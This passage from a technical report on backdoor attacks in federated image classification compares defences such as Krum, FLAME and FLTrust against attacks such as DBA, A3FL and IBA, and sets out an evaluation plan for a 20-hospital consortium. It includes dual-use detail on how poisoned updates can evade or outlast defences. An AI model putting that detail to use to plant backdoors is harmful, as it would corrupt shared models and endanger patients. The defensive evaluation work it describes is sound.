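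Krum⁺ also needs far more clean data than FLTrust, which works with about 100 examples. In these experiments, the server has 2,000 images, nearly as many as each client's 2,400, and they come from the same training set as the clients' data. Fenaux and colleagues expect a real operator to collect its data independently of the clients, but they did not test server data from a different distribution. To collect that much data independently, a hospital consortium would have to find roughly as many extra labelled, representative and unpoisoned records as one member hospital holds.

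The operator cannot directly check the outcome either, because it does not know the trigger and so cannot measure the ASR. In Fenaux and colleagues' experiments with Krum⁺, the ASR had stopped changing by the time accuracy on the server's data levelled off, after about 20 passes through 2,000 images. An operator can use that plateau in accuracy to decide when to stop, but not to choose the gradient limit, which the researchers set by experiment and changed with the amount of data.

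The largest uncertainty is whether anyone has yet attacked Krum⁺ in the best possible way. Fenaux and colleagues argue that their attacks are also adaptive against the combination, because they send the largest malicious update that the aggregation rule will accept. This assumes that a larger update always survives fine-tuning better. Two attacks from earlier research give reason to doubt it. These are the results for the stamped trigger:

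| Attack | Size of its updates, according to Fenaux and colleagues | ASR under Krum alone | ASR after fine-tuning alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model replacement | Large | 100% | 6% |
| Neurotoxin | Small | 4% | 99% |

Krum⁺, which combines Krum with fine-tuning, stopped both attacks. Krum stopped the small updates and fine-tuning removed the backdoor that used large ones, the reverse of what the theory predicts. Size alone therefore does not determine whether a backdoor survives, and an attacker might do better with a smaller update trained specifically to withstand fine-tuning.

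Fenaux and colleagues tried one attack of that kind, Forget-Me-Not, against clipped super-fine-tuning alone. With eight malicious clients, its ASR fell from 95.5% to 35.7%. The ordinary stamped trigger, also with eight malicious clients and with no special preparation, kept an ASR of 98.7%. Forget-Me-Not was designed for models trained in one place, and its poor result is due more to how badly it transfers to federated learning than to the strength of the defence.

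No one seems to have independently replicated the Krum⁺ results yet, or published a later attack aimed at its combination of Krum and fine-tuning. Fenaux and colleagues have published their code, so other researchers can attempt both. A useful first test would keep Krum in place and optimise the malicious update for the effect that remains after fine-tuning.

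## How far do experimental choices decide the result?

Experimental choices can reverse which defence appears to work. In tests of one trigger on CIFAR-10, Dao and colleagues found that when malicious clients attacked repeatedly, Krum stopped the backdoor but the trimmed mean did not. The opposite happened when the clients attacked in a single round with enlarged updates. A consortium that picks a defence from a published table therefore assumes that its own conditions are similar to the experiment's, but few published experiments resemble a setting with 20 hospitals that all take part in every round.

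### When the attack starts and stops

In BackFed's CIFAR-10 experiments, the server samples 10 of 100 clients per round, and the attacker controls 10 of the 100. The model trains for 2,000 rounds without an attacker, until its accuracy reaches 74%. It then trains for another 300 rounds with the defence switched on, so that it can adjust to the new rule. The attack lasts 300 rounds, and 300 honest rounds follow. Each sampled malicious client adds the trigger to 20 of the 64 images in each training batch. The attackers can collude, but they don't know the aggregation rule or anything about the honest clients.

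In the single-round version, the malicious clients take part only once and enlarge their updates to replace the global model. These are the attack success rates (ASRs) for a fixed pattern stamped on the image, averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack window:

| Rule | Repeated attack | Single-round attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58.2% | 99.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 0.8% |
| Norm limit | 48.9% | 0.0% |
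| Median | 59.5% | 49.8% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 75.8% |
| FoolsGold | 86.5% | 100.0% |

In the repeated attack, the malicious updates differ only slightly from honest ones, so the trimmed mean has little to trim. Enlarged updates are easier to trim or shorten. According to Dao and colleagues, Krum fails in the single-round attack because the enlarged updates are close to each other, which gives them good scores. This failure requires at least two attackers in the same round, so a lone malicious hospital could not exploit it. But Krum withstood the single-round attack on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters divided by writer, where the ASR was 0.6%.

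Whether the trimmed mean looks better than no defence also depends on when the attack success rate (ASR) is measured. During the repeated attack, the trimmed mean had a higher ASR than plain averaging (no defence). After the attack stopped, the ASR stayed above 50% for 20 rounds under the trimmed mean and for 263 under plain averaging. For a consortium whose malicious member stays until the model's release, the ASR during the attack is the relevant measurement.

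Other settings can change when the attack starts. In *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, Simon Lachnit and Ghassan Karame describe an example from A3FL, an attack that predicts how the global model will move and adapts its trigger accordingly. In A3FL's original experiments, the honest clients' learning rate drops sharply when the attack begins, so honest training does less to remove the backdoor. With a constant learning rate ten times as high, the backdoor's average success after the attack fell by about 42% and its lifespan by up to 79%. Main-task accuracy also fell, by up to 9.7%.

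### How many clients take part, and how many attack

If 10 of 100 clients are attackers and each round samples 10 clients at random, a round contains one attacker on average, but 33% of rounds contain none, 41% contain one, and 26% contain two or more. If 2 of 20 hospitals are malicious and all 20 take part in every round, the share of attackers is also 10%, but every round contains exactly two.

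The required strength of an attack depends heavily on the malicious share. Lachnit and Karame explain this with a simple model of one round under plain averaging:

$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^t - (1-\alpha)\,\eta_b\,\nabla F_b - \alpha\,\beta\,\eta_b\,\nabla F_m$$

Here $\alpha$ is the malicious share, $\eta_b$ is the honest clients' learning rate, and $\beta$ is the ratio of the attackers' learning rate to $\eta_b$. $F_b$ and $F_m$ are the losses that the honest and malicious clients try to minimize. If the gradients of these losses are equally long and point in opposite directions, the attackers prevail when $\beta$ exceeds $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$. Among 20 hospitals, this threshold is 19 if one is malicious, 9 if two are, 4 if four are and 1.5 if eight are. A norm limit can easily catch an update 19 times the usual length, but one 1.5 times the usual length may look ordinary. Real gradients conflict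 only partly, so the exact thresholds matter less than how fast they fall as the malicious share grows.

A comparison can mislead if it changes the number of attackers and something else at the same time. The original study of DBA, the distributed backdoor attack, compared four clients that each trained on one piece of a trigger with a single client that used the whole trigger, and attributed the four clients' better result to splitting the trigger. In a series of 875 training runs, Lian and colleagues separated the two changes by comparing one attacker using the whole trigger, four attackers each using the whole trigger, and four attackers each using one piece.

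Adding attackers raised the attack success rate (ASR) in every run of every configuration, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average. When both forms of the attack were equally well tuned, splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the ASR by −16.5 to +18.5 points. In a close reproduction of DBA's own experiment, the ASR after 100 honest rounds was 8.5 points higher with the split trigger than with a single attacker who struck once, which matches the published advantage. But with four attackers who each used the whole trigger, the ASR was 22.8 points higher than with the single attacker, so splitting the trigger had weakened the attack.

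Even this conclusion depends on where the pieces of the trigger sit in the image, which few papers report. DBA puts them close together in one corner. When Lian and colleagues moved them to the four corners, splitting the trigger went from a disadvantage of 9.6 points to an advantage of 16.6 points on CIFAR-10, measured after 100 honest rounds.

The confusion also affects tests of defences, which often include DBA. Of 15 such papers that Lian and colleagues examined, four do not report how many clients carry out the attack, and eight do not report whether the malicious clients take part in every round or only when the server samples them. If either fact is missing, a reader cannot use the result to judge how a defence would perform against four colluding hospitals.

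None of the 15 papers tests whether single pieces of the trigger still work. In Lian and colleagues' experiments, the best single piece typically reached 86% of the whole trigger's ASR when the attackers had trained on pieces, and 19% when they had trained on the whole trigger. A defence could therefore pass a test with the whole trigger even though a single piece still works. This did not happen with the repairs Lian and colleagues tried, but only testing the pieces can rule it out.

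### How the experiment divides the data

Most experiments create non-IID data artificially, by drawing each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution. Smaller values of its parameter, usually also called $\alpha$, make the mixes more uneven. Dao and colleagues found values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 in earlier work, so two papers that both report "non-IID" results may have tested quite different federations.

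The 2025 benchmark *SoK* compares IID data with a Dirichlet value of 0.5 in a federation where every client takes part in every round. It covers 15 attacks, 17 defences, two datasets and two training algorithms, or 2,040 combinations in all. These are the ASRs on MNIST's handwritten digits, averaged over seven attacks, when clients train for several steps before they report:

| Rule | IID data | Non-IID data |
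|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 90.9% | 75.7% |
| Krum | 20.0% | 45.8% |
| Bulyan | 19.9% | 58.7% |
| FLAME | 6.3% | 40.3% |
| FLTrust | 21.0% | 13.8% |
| FoolsGold | 76.0% | 35.5% |

FLAME is the best of these on IID data, and FLTrust is the best on non-IID data. FLTrust judges clients against the server's own data, which in this benchmark come from the same distribution as the clients' data. FoolsGold's ASR is lower on non-IID data, but this has little value because its main-task accuracy was only 25%.

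The effect of uneven data depends on the attack. Averaged over the defences in the same setting, the ASR of the simple *BadNets* trigger rose from 63% on IID data to 90% on non-IID data, while DBA's fell from 59% to 36%. An evaluation with only one of these attacks could conclude that heterogeneity helps attackers or that it hinders them, depending on which attack it used. DBA's fall is compatible with Ye and colleagues' finding that defences against it weaken when class mixes differ, since a defence can become less effective even where the undefended attack also becomes weaker.

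The ranking of two detectors can also reverse between experiments on different datasets. On CIFAR-10, Dao and colleagues found that Multi-Krum, which averages the updates with the best Krum scores, removed 83% of the malicious updates with the fixed pattern, while DeepSight removed 10%. On FEMNIST, Multi-Krum removed 26% and DeepSight 94%. Differences in the data may explain this, but the FEMNIST experiment also used a different model, 3,550 clients instead of 100, and 30 clients per round instead of 10. A hospital cannot tell from these results which detector would suit its own images.

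### Training settings

Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate or the number of passes through the data. Lachnit and Karame reviewed 15 attack papers and found that malicious clients made between 1 and 15 passes per round, while honest clients almost always made 2. The wider range for malicious clients suggests that researchers tuned the attacks more carefully than the honest clients' training.

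To measure the effect, Lachnit and Karame changed one honest setting at a time and let the attackers adjust the corresponding setting of their own. They tested A3FL, FCBA and two other attacks. Chameleon makes poisoned images resemble the target class inside the network, and DarkFed needs no real training data. The experiments had 100 clients, 10 of them malicious and 10 per round, and no defence. The table shows by how many percentage points the best ASR the attacker could reach fell:

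| Change in the honest clients' training | A3FL | Chameleon | DarkFed | FCBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate from 0.05 to 0.5 | 4.3 | 51.8 | 41.3 | 32.3 |
| Passes per round from 2 to 20 | 13.0 | 62.2 | 35.5 | 27.3 |
| Weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1.8 | 4.7 | 14.5 | 9.9 |

Weight decay pulls every parameter towards zero. The other two changes make honest updates larger, so they overwrite more of the backdoor. Lachnit and Karame also argue that these settings help a model learn general patterns instead of memorising individual examples, which makes it less likely to learn a trigger.

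The recommended settings are a learning rate of 0.15, batches of 32 images and ten passes per round. With these settings and no defence, Chameleon's attack success rate fell from 72% to 12%, even when the attacker tuned all its own settings in response. Main-task accuracy fell from 89% to 85%. A researcher using the original settings could easily have credited a similar drop in attack success to a defence.

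The recommended settings help less against an attacker who keeps participating, such as a malicious hospital that takes part until the model's release. For A3FL without a defence, they lowered the average ASR by 51.5 points after the attack, but by only 10.3 points during it.

Lachnit and Karame say the settings add no computational overhead, because the model reached 80% accuracy in 164 rounds instead of 247. But each client makes ten passes per round instead of two, so a hospital that took part in every round would make 1,640 passes instead of 494, more than three times as many. Fewer rounds reduce communication, which may be worth the extra computation for a few well-equipped institutions.

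Hospitals would also have to agree on the settings. When Lachnit and Karame let each client pick its own at random, training failed to converge in four of six experiments.

Attacks need fair tuning as well. Lian and colleagues first chose the number of passes that suited attackers with the whole trigger. On small networks, attackers with split triggers then did up to 56.1 points worse. When each kind of attacker could use its best setting, those with split triggers did 0.8 to 8.7 points better. Similarly, tuning an attack against one defence and reusing it against another could make the second defence look stronger than it is.

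### Where to set the pass mark

Fenaux and colleagues count a defence as successful if the ASR stays below 50%, while Ye and colleagues require it to stay below 20%. Applying both limits to BackFed's CIFAR-10 results for seven aggregation rules gives different numbers of successful defences. The last column applies the 50% limit to the highest ASR in any round instead of the average over the last 30 rounds of the attack:

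| Repeated attack | ASR without a defence | Average below 50% | Average below 20% | Peak below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | 58.2% | 3 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| DBA | 37.8% | 6 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| Edge-case, which uses rare images as triggers | 46.6% | 4 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| A3FL | 96.9% | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| IBA | 100.0% | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

Plain averaging, with no defence, would pass the 50% test against two of the attacks. The norm limit passes against the edge-case attack with an average ASR of 46.8%, slightly worse than using no defence. A pass mark is meaningful only alongside the ASRs of the undefended model and a clean one.

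A combined score can hide the same problem. *SoK* adds the share of accuracy that a model keeps under attack to one minus the ASR, so a perfect defence scores 2. The best defences scored about 1.6 on non-IID data. A model could get that score by keeping all its accuracy with an ASR of 40%, or by keeping 70% of its accuracy with an ASR of 10%. A hospital might accept the first model for research, but neither for diagnosis.

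High detection rates do not guarantee a low attack success rate (ASR). In BackFed's tests, BackdoorIndicator, which gives the model an extra task to reveal backdoors, caught 99.3% of the malicious updates from the IBA attack, yet the ASR was still 100%. IBA can exploit features that a clean model already has. About 86% of the updates the detector removed in this test were honest.

Multi-Krum's detection results in BackFed are also better than an operator could expect. Dao and colleagues gave the server the number of malicious updates in each round, and it removed exactly that many. It therefore removed nothing in rounds without attackers, which guaranteed the reported false-alarm rate of 0%.

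### When similar experiments disagree

Two tests of FLAME show that results can depend heavily on details even when the main settings match. Dao et al. and Lian et al. both trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, 10 per round, and a Dirichlet value of 0.5, and both used fixed triggers and repeated attacks. Under FLAME, the backdoor reached an attack success rate of 84% in Dao et al. and 28% in Lian et al.

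The first study had ten malicious clients, each poisoning 20 images per batch, while the second had four, each poisoning 5. The heavier poisoning probably explains part of the difference in results. Lian and colleagues also started from a more accurate model. Neither study varied these settings one at a time under FLAME, so it is unknown how much each contributed.

Programming errors can also make results disagree. Lian and colleagues report that their first program passed batch-normalisation statistics, which are running averages of values inside the network, through the defences. This spoiled all their defended CIFAR-10 runs, which they had to repeat. Dao and colleagues found that A3FL's published code allowed pixel values that no real image could have, and that the attack became much weaker when they corrected this. They also found an error in 3DFed's code that made that attack harder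 for DeepSight to detect. A consortium that reuses published code should first reproduce known results, including one in which the defence fails.

### What results from 100 sampled clients mean for 20 institutions

Of the 15 attack papers that Lachnit and Karame reviewed, five sample 10 of 100 clients per round and only four have every client take part. BackFed's CIFAR-10 experiments also sample 10 of 100. DarkFed's original setup comes closest to the 20 hospitals, with 20 clients, four malicious, over 100 rounds. Dao and colleagues acknowledge that their settings may not capture cross-silo federations, whose members can have vastly different data.

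Some conclusions could carry over because their causes do not depend on sampling. In either kind of federation, more attackers submit more poisoned updates, so a fair comparison has to keep their number fixed. A trigger that makes a clean model misclassify inputs will work however many clients trained the model. A norm limit will still scale down enlarged updates and let small malicious ones through. These are reasons to expect effects in the same direction among 20 hospitals, though not the same percentages.

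DBA's weakness under random sampling would probably not apply to colluding hospitals, because Dao and colleagues found the attack stronger and longer-lasting when the malicious clients took part together. FLDetector caught only 20% of malicious updates on CIFAR-10, but this result is equally uninformative about a consortium. The method relies on each client's history, and a server that samples 10 of 100 clients per round receives an update from each one only about once in ten rounds.

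The ASR and accuracy figures should not carry over. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images divided evenly, each of 100 clients has about 500, while each of 20 institutions would have 2,500. Larger local datasets make honest updates less noisy, which helps a detector, but they also let an attacker train its backdoor on more varied images. With 20 participants, the server can compare each update with 19 others instead of 9. Some of these effects oppose each other, so only an experiment with 20 clients can determine the net effect.

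### An evaluation plan for 20 hospitals

Suppose 20 hospitals want to test one defence before they train a shared image classifier. Every hospital takes part in every round with equal weight, and one is a children's hospital whose patients differ from the other hospitals'.

The plan starts with the trust assumptions. A separate company runs the server, sees every update, and applies the agreed rule and settings. It does not misuse the updates, and outsiders cannot change its software. At least 12 hospitals are honest and hold unpoisoned data. If the defence needs reference data, the plan states who supplied it, how many images it contains and how they differ from the hospitals' own. The results would not cover a dishonest operator or a supplier that can control most of the hospitals.

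The attackers control their hospitals' training and updates from the first round to the model's release. The test federation contains 1, 2, 4 or 8 attackers, where 8 is the largest number for which Krum's guarantee can hold among 20 clients. For each number, the attackers have one of the four levels of knowledge described earlier: nothing about the rule, the rule alone, the rule and its parameters, or the rule, its parameters and the current honest updates. The evaluators design and separately tune the strongest attack they can for each level.

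This gives 16 combinations with the defence. The evaluators also train with plain averaging at each number of attackers, and they add two conditions without attackers, one with the defence and one without it. Ten runs of each of the 22 conditions make 220 training runs for one trigger, far fewer than the 875 that Lian and colleagues ran. If the budget allows, a second series should let the attackers act only in the last round before release and enlarge their updates, because a defence that stops a repeated attack with small updates may not stop this one.

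The hospitals choose their training settings for accuracy before any attack and then keep them fixed. Each run uses a new random seed and a new selection of malicious hospitals, but the children's hospital is always honest. All conditions use the same set of seeds, and each larger malicious group contains the smaller ones, so differences between conditions do not come from a lucky choice of attackers.

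The evaluators record four things:

- **ASR:** the value for the released model, the average over the last 30 rounds and the peak, each next to the ASR of a clean model
- **Accuracy:** the overall figure and the figure for each hospital's own patients
- **Wrongly excluded members:** the share of rounds in which the defence rejects each honest hospital
- **Variation:** the result of every run, as well as the average

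An average rate of wrongful exclusion could hide how often the defence excludes the children's hospital. If the defence rejects it in 90% of rounds and never rejects the other 18 honest hospitals, the average for all 19 is less than 5%. A rule such as the median doesn't exclude any hospital outright, so evaluators of such a rule have to rely on the model's accuracy for the children's hospital's own patients.

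Ten runs are still a small sample. If the backdoor fails in all ten, its true chance of success in a new run could be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. If it failed in all of five runs, that upper limit would be 45%, and with 30 runs it would be 10%. The hospitals should therefore do more runs of the conditions that matter most to them, and decide in advance what ASR they would tolerate.

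Each test supports a different claim:

| Test | Result | What the hospitals may claim |
|---|---|---|
| No attackers, with and without the defence | Similar accuracy at every hospital | The defence costs little in normal use |
| Attackers who know nothing about the rule | Low ASR | The defence stops these attacks while the rule stays secret |
| Attackers who know the rule, with or without its parameters | Low ASR | The defence resists the attacks tried by members with that knowledge |
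| Attackers who also see the honest updates | Low ASR | The defence resists the attacks tried even if updates leak |
| One unusual honest hospital | Few exclusions and good accuracy for its patients | The defence treats this kind of specialist fairly |

Each claim about attackers holds only up to the number of attackers tested. Suppose the defence stops one malicious hospital at every level of knowledge, but stops two only when they cannot see the honest updates. The hospitals could then say that it withstood the tested attacks by any one member, and by any two members who could not see the honest updates. If two members share an IT supplier that can read every hospital's updates, the hospitals should plan for the case in which the defence failed.
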